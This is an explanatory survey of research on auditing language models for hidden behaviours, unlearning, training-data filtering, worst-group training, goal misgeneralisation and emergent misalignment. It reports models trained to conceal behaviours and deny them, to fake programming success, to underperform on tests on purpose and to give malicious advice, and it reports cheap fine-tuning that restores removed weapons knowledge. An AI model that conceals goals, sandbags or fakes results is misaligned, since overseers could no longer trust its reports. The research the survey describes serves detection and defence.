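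In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested an intermediate case in which the secret was the user's gender. They trained Gemma 2 9B to answer as if the user were always a woman, or always a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. A second model, the auditor, then tried to guess the gender. Inspecting activations helped, and could reveal words related to women even while the model denied knowing. But prompting worked better. One effective method was to write the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is", and let the model continue. The auditor also knew that the secret was the user's gender, so it had only two answers to choose from.

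Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, removed that advantage. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or faking success on impossible programming problems. Each behaviour was trained in two ways, and each of those was combined with two ways of training the model not to confess. An investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model with no information about what to look for, then made ten guesses. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

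| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the investigator began | 51.6% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful tools, a helper model wrote many varied prompts. Without the helper model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Tools that inspect or edit activations had worked well on bias, but their benefit here depended on how the models were trained. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit and lowered it by nearly 4 points on the models with the stronger training against confession.

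Steering a model towards honesty starts in much the same way as the gender edit. Sheshadri and colleagues compared activations for honest and dishonest answers, took the difference as a direction, and added it to the model's activations. The model often responded by confessing to misbehaviour it did not have, so the investigator followed false leads. Researchers can write labelled pairs for honesty, so a lack of labels does not explain this failure. They can know that a model should be honest without knowing what it is hiding. The gender edit reduces a measured harm, but these experiments show no comparable benefit against a hidden goal.

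One of the 14 behaviours was a kind of bias. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the AI company, and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the tools that used activations helped to find it. But when a helper model made the target model write users' messages, it wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. This showed the investigator which detail to change. As in the résumé test, but with the employer changed instead of the name, the investigator compared how the model treated people from different companies. The investigator identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the model had learned it.

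A better investigator might get more out of the internal tools. In the model that faked programming solutions, a sparse autoencoder found features about competitive programming problems. These pointed towards the right answer, but the investigator kept asking generic questions. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an earlier auditing exercise in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective.

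Prompting can also fail. In another exercise, auditors who could see only a model's outputs failed to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. All these hidden behaviours came from brief additional training, which tends to leave readable traces in a small part of the model. A goal that developed gradually during a model's main training could be harder to find by any of these methods.

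## Removing data from models, for privacy and for safety

Developers who want to remove a patient's medical record from a model, or knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon, can identify the text the model would learn it from. This gives them an easier start than developers trying to remove a hidden goal that nobody has identified. Privacy researchers worked on removing data from models first, and catastrophic-risk researchers later adopted their vocabulary and some of their methods. But a method that can delete a few records may fail to delete a whole subject, or the reverse.

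### Memorisation

A model has memorised a training example if it gets that example right only because it trained on it. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) quote a standard measure. For an example with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$ in a dataset $D$, the memorisation score is

$$\Pr[f(x_i)=y_i \text{ after training on } D] - \Pr[f(x_i)=y_i \text{ after training on } D \text{ without example } i].$$

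Suppose one photograph of a cat in a large collection is mislabelled "chair". If 90% of models trained on the whole collection label it a chair, but only 1% of models trained without it do, its memorisation score is the difference, 0.89. A correctly labelled cat would score close to zero, because models can learn to recognise it from the other cat photographs. Models therefore tend to memorise unusual examples. A private telephone number is unusual in this sense, because a model couldn't guess it from the rest of the data.

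Computing this score for a language model would mean training it many times, so developers use a test that needs less computation. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, took about a million passages from the training data of Google's Gemma models. They gave each model the first 50 tokens (words or word fragments) of a passage and checked whether it produced the next 50. An identical continuation counted as exact memorisation, and one that differed by up to 10% counted as approximate. Every Gemma model trained in the ordinary way had memorised some passages, though newer ones had memorised fewer. The test can miss a passage that some other prompt would extract, so a result of zero would not prove that a model had memorised nothing.

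### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits memorisation in advance by limiting how much any one record can affect the trained model. Take two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except that $D$ has one extra record. Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce many different models. A training method $\mathcal{A}$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $R$ of possible models,

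$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\mathcal{A}(D') \in R] + \delta,$$

and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a tiny extra allowance.

If $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, adding a record can make any outcome at most $e \approx 2.72$ times as likely. Suppose a model trained without Ana's hospital record would have a 1% chance of naming her illness. Training on the record can raise that chance to 2.7% at most. Someone who starts out 50% sure that her record was in the data can become at most 73% sure by studying the model.

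To train a model this way, a developer works out how each passage would change the model and shrinks any change above a fixed size. They then add up the changes from a large batch of passages and mix in random noise. The noise mostly hides the effect of any single passage but leaves patterns that many passages share. This works well only with very large batches. Sinha and colleagues used about 518,000 passages at each of 100,000 steps to train VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The model is small by current standards, but they describe it as the largest openly available language model trained from the start with such a guarantee.

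VaultGemma's guarantee is $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ for each passage of 1,024 tokens. With $\varepsilon = 2$, Ana's 1% could rise to 7.4%. This is a worst-case limit. Sinha and colleagues detected no memorisation in the test with 50-token continuations. The table compares the model's scores with those of two models trained without differential privacy.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
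|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. On HellaSwag, VaultGemma did worse than that, scoring well below GPT-2. The largest loss was on trivia, where many questions depend on facts that appear in few documents. Differential privacy restricts what a model can learn from so few documents. Some of the gap may have other causes, because VaultGemma used the data and training recipe of the older Gemma 2.

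### Why the guarantee does not cover widespread knowledge

Differential privacy protects one record at a time. Suppose Ana's illness appears in $k$ records. Removing them one by one gives a chain of datasets, and each link multiplies the bound by $e^{\varepsilon}$. If $D_k$ is the dataset without any of the $k$ records and $\delta = 0$, then

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D) \in R] \le e^{k\varepsilon} \Pr[\mathcal{A}(D_k) \in R].$$

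With $\varepsilon = 1$, two records could raise the 1% chance to as much as 7.4%. For five records the bound is 148%, which sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 100%.

This weakness already matters for privacy. VaultGemma's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record under the guarantee. For a short document repeated seven times, $k\varepsilon$ is 14, so the formula would allow the copies together to make an outcome about 1.2 million times as likely. A secret that many people have posted online gets even less protection.

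Knowledge that could help someone build a weapon is often far more widespread than one person's private information. One collection of papers that researchers use to represent this knowledge, with less sensitive material standing in for the most dangerous, contains 24,453 documents. Differential privacy's bound is too loose to be useful for a collection of that size. This does not prove that a model will learn the subject, but differential privacy is meant to let models learn what many documents have in common. VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, answered about half of a set of school science questions correctly, when guessing would have got about a quarter.

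A developer could keep the bound tight for 1,000 records by choosing a much smaller $\varepsilon$, such as 0.001. But the bound applies to all topics equally, so the model would struggle to learn any subject covered by only 1,000 documents, however harmless. Differential privacy could still help if a dangerous detail had leaked in a single document, but it offers no general protection against weapons knowledge.

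### From the right to erasure to dangerous knowledge

European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased. But if a company has already trained a model on the data, deleting the original file doesn't remove the data's influence on the model. Machine unlearning began as a response to this problem. The name comes from a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang, who imagined systems that could forget data "completely and quickly".

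The most reliable solution is to retrain the model without the deleted records, but this can be extremely expensive for a large model, so researchers look for ways to adjust the existing model until it resembles the retrained one. They usually define this resemblance with the inequality from differential privacy, which here requires every outcome to be nearly as likely for the adjusted model as for the retrained one.

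By this definition, a developer can remove a document from a model without removing the information in it. If a nurse asks a company to remove her article about flu vaccines, a model retrained without it would still contain information about flu vaccines from other articles, and the company would have fully met her request. But if the company removed a paper about making a virus more infectious, the same result would be a failure, because the model would have learned the same information from other papers. Triantafillou and colleagues propose using "untraining" for removing particular records and keeping "unlearning" for removing a whole body of knowledge or behaviour. The two tasks are the same only if the developer can list every document that contains the knowledge.

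Interest in removing whole subjects from models grew after Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published a test of dangerous knowledge in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 4,157 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which experts wrote at a cost of more than $200,000. To avoid giving attackers a manual, Li and colleagues included subjects close to the most dangerous knowledge but left out that knowledge itself. They also kept 122 biology questions private because these were too sensitive. Two models scored similarly on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable substitute for the private ones.

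### How one unlearning algorithm works

Li and colleagues also developed an unlearning algorithm, which has six steps:

1. Collect two sets of text. The forget set covers the dangerous subject, and the retain set is ordinary text from Wikipedia.
2. Copy the model. The original stays fixed, and training changes only the copy.
3. Choose a keyword for the subject, such as "bioterrorism". Run the original model on a sentence describing it as a novice in that subject and on one describing it as an expert. Subtract the expert activations from the novice activations to get a direction $\mathbf{h}$.
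4. For each forget text $x_f$, push the copy's activations in that direction by reducing $L_{\text{forget}} = \lVert M_{\text{copy}}(x_f) - (M_{\text{original}}(x_f) + c\,\mathbf{h}) \rVert^2$. The number $c$ sets how far to push.
5. For each retain text $x_r$, keep the copy close to the original by reducing $L_{\text{retain}} = \lVert M_{\text{copy}}(x_r) - M_{\text{original}}(x_r) \rVert^2$.
6. Adjust the copy to reduce $L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ sets how much weight to give to preserving harmless abilities, and repeat with new texts.

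If the original's activation on a forget text is $(4, 1)$ and $c\,\mathbf{h}$ is $(-3, 0)$, the target is $(1, 1)$. The copy's forget loss starts at 9 and falls to zero as its activation reaches the target. Karvonen and Marks also found their gender direction by subtracting activations, but they edited the activations each time the model ran, whereas this algorithm changes the model itself. A later version, RMU, pushes activations towards a random direction, without comparing novice and expert.

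A successful removal leaves the model with a low score on the dangerous questions and changes little else. Each question has four possible answers, so a model with no relevant knowledge should score about 25%. To check for other changes, Li and colleagues tested conversational ability with MT-Bench and general knowledge with MMLU, the exam also used to check the gender edit for side effects.

| Model | Dangerous biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
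|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, before | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% | 7.33 |
| Zephyr 7B, after | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% | 7.20 |
| Yi 34B, before | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% | 7.65 |
| Yi 34B, after | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% | 7.11 |

The algorithm cut Zephyr's biology score from 40.5 points above chance to 4.3 points above it, removing about 89% of the measured knowledge. Scores on introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need to know, also fell sharply, but the overall MMLU score obscures this damage. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure the benefit would justify the harm to general abilities.

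### How removed knowledge comes back

Li and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could recover the knowledge. An automated search for prompts that defeat safeguards worked on the original Yi model in fewer than 50 steps but failed on the edited model even after 2,500. However, they tried this attack on only two questions, and it changed only the prompts, not the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can also fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller set of texts.

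Later research found that fine-tuning often restores what unlearning removed. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They applied RMU to models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and then fine-tuned them on medical papers. The edited models predicted medical text very poorly at first but improved almost immediately. Much of the knowledge had probably survived in a form the models could no longer use, so a little training was enough to make it usable again.

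Unlearning can also fail without any fine-tuning. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) points out that a model may fail to answer a question but still answer a paraphrase of it. This affects privacy as well as safety, because a person's address has not been erased if it can still be recovered. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) introduces an unlearning method but warns that passing current tests does not prove the information can never be recovered. It recommends combining unlearning with careful data selection and access controls.

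### Filtering the training data

Developers can filter dangerous documents out of the training data so that they don't have to remove the documents' influence from the model later. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this approach by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They searched every document for terms from a list about dangerous biology. Any document with at least two such terms could go to a classifier, which checked whether it was actually dangerous. This two-stage process added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

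The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the list had flagged, about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the data for a final training stage. The filtered models scored about the same as guessing when they had to judge each possible answer separately, with no measurable loss of general ability. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of related biology, over ten times as much as models protected only after training could withstand.

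That resistance is weaker than it sounds. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attacker with suitable data and the skill to use it could reverse the safeguard with less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues expected the data to be harder to obtain than the computing, since WMDP had cost over $200,000 to make, but they did not measure how much expert-quality data an attacker would need.

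A filtered model can still use dangerous information included in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a relevant passage with each question, the filtered models answered well. A second safeguard, applied after training, disrupts a model's activations on dangerous text. It reduced this problem, but no combination of safeguards they tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. They note, however, that a person who can already find the right document may gain little from having a model read it.

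Developers have also tried filtering their own models' training data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chance is 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance (2.9 of 8.7 points). Scores on harmless subjects did not fall significantly. The most accurate classifier was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so the researchers used a smaller one. Combining the two classifiers made the filter worse, perhaps because the researchers had measured accuracy on artificial documents that differed from real training data. They did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

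Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents can spare more harmless text. Rathi and Radford labeled medical words and phrases with a sparse autoencoder, the tool that earlier helped researchers remove a gender shortcut, then trained a low-compute classifier on those labels. With medical tokens removed from the training data, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With whole documents removed instead, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute.

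In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to document filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. They then measured how much fine-tuning each model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the results for models with about 1 billion parameters.

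| Method | Medical tokens needed | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 time |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 20.4 times |

Suppression during training added a great deal more than unlearning after training, which added little. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of what the model had trained on. Suppression also made the model somewhat worse at biology. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well models predict medical text in general, so their results do not measure how long it would take to restore a particular dangerous skill.

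The evidence on specialised biological models is less encouraging. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein-sequence models of up to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. This made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins, with little change on other proteins, and the effect grew with model size. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the largest model's performance for $47 to $79 of computing. The cost rose with model size, so filtering may offer more protection in larger models, but these results give little reason to rely on it alone.

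Another approach lets the model learn the knowledge but confines it to parameters that the developer can delete. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that this method balanced removing biology knowledge with keeping other knowledge better than two filters did. The method also works when some labels are wrong, because unlabelled biology text still mostly changes the parameters set aside for biology. A developer could release the model without those parameters and give the complete version only to approved researchers.

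### Which methods serve both aims

Differential privacy can prevent a model from repeating one patient's record, but not from learning a subject that thousands of documents explain, so it counts here as a privacy measure and not as a shared intervention.

The two fields overlap more in machine unlearning. *Forget What Comes Next* tests the same method on invented people's biographies and on WMDP, so researchers can use similar techniques for personal and dangerous information. But the two uses need different evidence of success. After an erasure request, the edited model should behave as if it had never trained on certain records, even if it retains knowledge of the subject. For weapons, the model should retain no knowledge of the subject, even after an attacker fine-tunes it. A method could pass either test and fail the other. Durable unlearning would help with both, but current methods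 don't reliably achieve it.

Filtering training data comes closest to an intervention that serves both privacy and safety. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a single preparation process that deletes duplicate passages to reduce memorisation, removes personal information and filters harmful content. A developer who already scans every document for one purpose can add another filter with modest extra effort. However, each filter serves only its own purpose. Removing telephone numbers, for example, leaves virology papers in the data, so the system serves both aims only if the developer includes both filters and tests each one. The experiments on dangerous knowledge did not measure privacy.

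Filtering may be less useful against bias. O'Brien and colleagues found that removing toxic text did not consistently make models harder to turn back towards harmful behaviour. They suspect that filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, whereas a model can pick up a general tendency, such as rudeness, from almost any text. Prejudice is probably closer to a tendency than to a fact about viruses. If so, deleting the worst documents would leave much of the prejudice in the rest, and a developer who wants a less biased model would have to change how the model behaves.

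## Training methods that serve both aims

To change how a model behaves, developers adjust its parameters to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the ones they wanted. They usually minimise the average loss over all the training examples, and an average can hide a small group. Suppose a program is right 98% of the time in the 95% of cases that come from one group, but only 40% of the time in the other 5%. Its overall accuracy still looks good:

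$$0.95 \times 98\% + 0.05 \times 40\% = 95.1\%.$$

The neglected 5% might be speakers with an unfamiliar accent for fairness researchers, and rare situations in which an AI agent could do serious damage for catastrophic-risk researchers.

### Shortcuts and worst-group training

A model often fails a small group because it has learned a shortcut, a rule that works for most training examples but isn't the one its developers intended. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) deliberately created such a shortcut by placing photographs of birds on backgrounds of land or water, with most of the waterbirds on water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land, so a model could classify most of the birds correctly from the background alone.

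Worst-group training changes what the developer minimises. If $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$ and $p_g$ is the group's share of the data, ordinary training minimises

$$\sum_g p_g L_g, \quad \text{whereas worst-group training minimises} \quad \max_g L_g.$$

Compare the program above with one that is right 94% of the time for the large group and 85% for the small one. The second program's overall accuracy is 93.55%, so a developer who cared only about the average would choose the first. Worst-group training favours the second, because its worst group does far better. (Training compares losses, not accuracies, but the principle is the same.)

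The new objective wasn't enough by itself for large networks. A large network can memorise all 56 waterbirds on land, which brings the training loss close to zero in every group and leaves the objective with little to correct. On photographs of celebrities, for example, worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1%. Sagawa and colleagues then stopped training early, before the network could memorise everything. The table compares ordinary training with the new objective plus early stopping.

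| Task | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: worst group | Worst-group training, stopped early: average | Worst-group training, stopped early: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Celebrity's hair colour | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| Whether one sentence contradicts another | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Accuracy on the worst groups rose by 12 to 47 percentage points, while average accuracy fell by 1 to 4. Stopping early doesn't explain the gains, because ordinary training that stopped early classified only 6.7% of the worst bird group correctly.

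The hair-colour task is also a fairness test, since few of the blond celebrities were men. Sagawa and colleagues formed one group for each combination of hair colour and gender. If accuracy were equal for men and women of each hair colour, the classifier would meet the equal-error-rates criterion. Worst-group training pushes towards this but doesn't guarantee it, and it cannot satisfy fairness criteria that conflict with equal error rates.

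Worst-group training has also helped on data about race. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports a test on income data in which Black people earning more than $50,000 made up about 1% of the sample. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 8% with ordinary training to 56% with worst-group training and 61% with a refined version, which was still wrong for almost four in ten people in that group.

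The method can go wrong if one group's labels contain more errors than the others'. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that the model must then either memorise the errors or have a higher loss for that group. Groups with a history of unfair treatment may well have the least reliable labels.

### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

An AI agent can also learn a shortcut that looks like a goal. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses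 them to pursue a goal its developers didn't intend.

An agent's score may not show whether it has learned the right goal. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that collected 59.13% of the moved coins, but a baseline agent collected 55.50%, and the difference could come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from partly learning the right goal.

The bird classifier and the CoinRun agent fail for similar reasons. In training, the background almost always matched the bird type, and the coin was almost always at the end of the level, so training did little to teach either system which feature mattered. More varied training helps both. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level could find it anywhere in the level.

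But the agent's failure is potentially more dangerous than the bird classifier's wrong answers, because an agent with the wrong goal can still plan and act effectively to achieve it.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies a worst-case method to this problem. Regret is the gap between the reward an agent earns in a level and the most it could have earned. During training, an adversary chooses levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent learns to reduce it. An agent that ran to the wrong place would have high regret in levels where the two goals require different behavior, so it would see more of those levels. In one game about finding cheese, agents trained this way learned the right goal even when only 1% of the available levels distinguished the two goals.

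Using regret also avoids a problem like the one with noisy labels. An impossible level gives a low reward however well the agent plays, but its regret is zero, so the adversary isn't rewarded for choosing it. Researchers also don't have to label each level with the goal it tests.

Both methods still need training examples that expose the mistake. Worst-group training needs someone to name the groups, which is feasible for race or gender when the data record them. Listing every situation in which a future agent's goal might differ from the intended one is much harder. For takeover, the crucial situation would be one in which the agent really could seize power, and developers can't safely include that in training. Worst-case training has measured benefits for fairness and for agents in simple games, but these experiments therefore can't establish that it makes takeover less likely.

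Recent language-model agents learn shortcuts too. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that can search the web or run code. Some learned to use a tool whenever a prompt contained superficial cues associated with that tool, even if the task didn't need it. Unnecessary tool use rose by up to 39%. The shortcut appeared only in agents that had already learned to use the tool reliably.

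### Learning from human preferences

Often developers can't write down the behaviour they want, so they ask people to choose between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developers then train the main model to produce answers that score highly. A common formula for the reward model is

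$$\Pr(\text{a rater prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers.

The scores combine the raters' judgements, so a minority's objections can be lost here as well. Suppose 5% of raters find a joke demeaning and always reject it, while the other 95% choose it over a plainer answer 60% of the time. The joke wins 57% of the comparisons ($0.95 \times 0.60$), and the reward model scores it about 0.28 higher than the plainer answer. Training then makes the model more likely to tell the joke.

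Fairness researchers worry about which raters' judgements the reward model has learned. Catastrophic-risk researchers also worry that no rater will notice when a very capable system's answer is wrong or harmful. A more representative group of raters could fix the first problem without helping with the second.

### A constitution based on public votes

In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model compares answers using a written list of principles called a constitution. Reading this list is easier than working out what thousands of raters had in mind. But someone still has to choose the principles, and at first Anthropic did.

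In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) instead asked the public how an AI system should behave. They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography. Participants voted on statements and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable entries.

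The researchers used the pattern of votes to sort participants into two opinion groups, then scored each statement by multiplying the probabilities that a member of each group would agree with it. If 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agreed, the statement would score $0.95 \times 0.60 = 0.57$. That is below the cut-off of 0.723, so the researchers would leave the statement out even though about 83% of all participants supported it.

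*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that the process still involves a form of majority rule. The scoring method protects a minority only if its members vote differently enough to form their own group, so members of a small ethnic minority spread across both groups would have no veto. Huang and colleagues couldn't balance the sample by race because the survey company's tools didn't track it.

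They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. The BBQ benchmark tests for social bias partly by asking questions that the supplied text doesn't answer, such as which of two people used drugs, and checking whether the model falls back on a stereotype. The public model was less biased in all nine BBQ categories, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. Its lower bias did not come with a loss of general knowledge, on which the two models scored 72.3% and 72.4%.

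The evidence on safety is much weaker. When raters tried to provoke harmful answers, the models differed by 22 Elo points, equivalent to one model winning about 53% of comparisons. The paper's text and table give different answers about which model had the advantage. Huang and colleagues also didn't directly measure how well either model followed its constitution, a gap that *C3AI* (2025) also noted. The experiment therefore shows that Collective Constitutional AI reduced a fairness harm, but provides no evidence that it reduced a catastrophic risk.

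### When narrow training causes broad misconduct

If toxic speech and dangerous behaviour have the same source inside a model, a method that reduces one might also reduce the other. Evidence for such a source comes from research on emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

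In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on correct advice didn't become misaligned. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, so a quick check for obvious errors would miss some harmful training data.

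To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, the tool that helped other researchers remove a gender shortcut. They compared how active each feature was before and after fine-tuning, then strengthened or weakened the features whose activity had increased most. One feature, which they called the toxic persona, responded to toxic speech and to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

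The feature could also serve as an early warning. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, a level at which the models gave no misaligned answers in the main test. Those answers appeared when 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. Further training on only about 120 examples of secure code removed the measured misalignment, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

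These results support a connection between toxic speech and wider misconduct, but the toxic persona was not the only cause. Strengthening it led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, though a sarcasm feature could produce such errors. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that some useful features had weakened and that reactivating them could restore good behaviour.

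*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) reports a similar variety in four openly available models. Strengthening one feature made one model give misaligned answers 62% of the time. In another model, three features produced different kinds of misconduct: delusions of grandeur, rigid rules about gender, and calls for mass mobilisation. The gender feature may be linked to prejudice, but Vetter and colleagues didn't test whether it affects decisions about people.

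They also searched a million web documents for the source of the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those human-written documents didn't reliably cause broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on AI-written questions and answers based on the same material did. Removing villain stories from the training data might therefore do little to prevent such misalignment.

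Models given different kinds of harmful training also share some of the components that push them towards misaligned answers. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, gave three copies of a small model harmful training, one in medicine, one in finance and one in extreme sports. They ranked the attention heads, components that carry information between words, by how strongly each pushed the model towards misaligned answers. The same three heads were in the top five for every copy. Restoring the original behaviour of each copy's top five cut the rate of misaligned answers from 39% to 23% for medicine, 51% to 13% for finance and 42% to 11% for sports. The test used only nine prompts, and some misalignment remained in every copy.

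Correcting one problem in a model can also leave others. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial advice raised a larger model's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the model towards honesty raised that score to 79.4%, but 24.2% of its answers were still misaligned.

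None of this shows that reducing discrimination would make takeover less likely. Wang and colleagues' main test had eight categories of question, including health, dangerous activities and power, but none on discrimination. A hiring model can favour certain names while writing politely, so a monitor for toxic personas might not detect it. An AI system that recommends bank robbery is also not necessarily able or inclined to seize power. The test counted a wish for more power as misaligned only if the answer was malicious, illegal or unethical. A monitor for the toxic persona could still serve both fields by catching models that have become abusive and generally harmful, if it also works outside these experiments.

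### Whether better bias scores mean safer models

A developer could also claim that a new model is fairer and safer because it scores higher on tests of both. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether such scores measure anything beyond general ability. The term means presenting an ordinary increase in ability as an improvement in safety.

They gave each model an ability score based on tests of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. Then they ranked the models by ability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no consistent relationship, and −1 means opposite rankings. The table gives the results for chat models, with every test scored so that higher means safer.

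| Test | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Social bias, when the text gives the answer (BBQ) | 0.77 |
| Group differences in decisions such as loans (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 |
| Stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | 0.29 |
| Resisting human-written prompts that defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
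| Social bias, when the text doesn't give the answer (BBQ) | −0.37 |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | −0.67 |
| Lacking dangerous biology knowledge (WMDP) | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the tests correlated closely with model ability. The two BBQ results show how much test design matters. When the text gives the answer, a model can score well through reading comprehension, so a more able model looks less biased. When the text doesn't give the answer, the model has to avoid guessing, and greater ability didn't help. Ren and colleagues criticise developers, including Google DeepMind, for reporting the first kind of result as evidence of safety.

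Low correlations for most bias tests suggest that developers can't rely on building larger models to fix bias. But with 26 models, the estimates are rough. A correlation of 0.33 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.6, so a fairly strong relationship remains possible. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and Ren and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis as training methods change.

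Ren and colleagues didn't report how bias scores relate to scores on dangerous knowledge, but their figures set a limit. If $b$ is a bias test's correlation with ability and $w$ is the weapons test's, the correlation between the two tests can be no higher than

$$bw + \sqrt{(1-b^2)(1-w^2)}.$$

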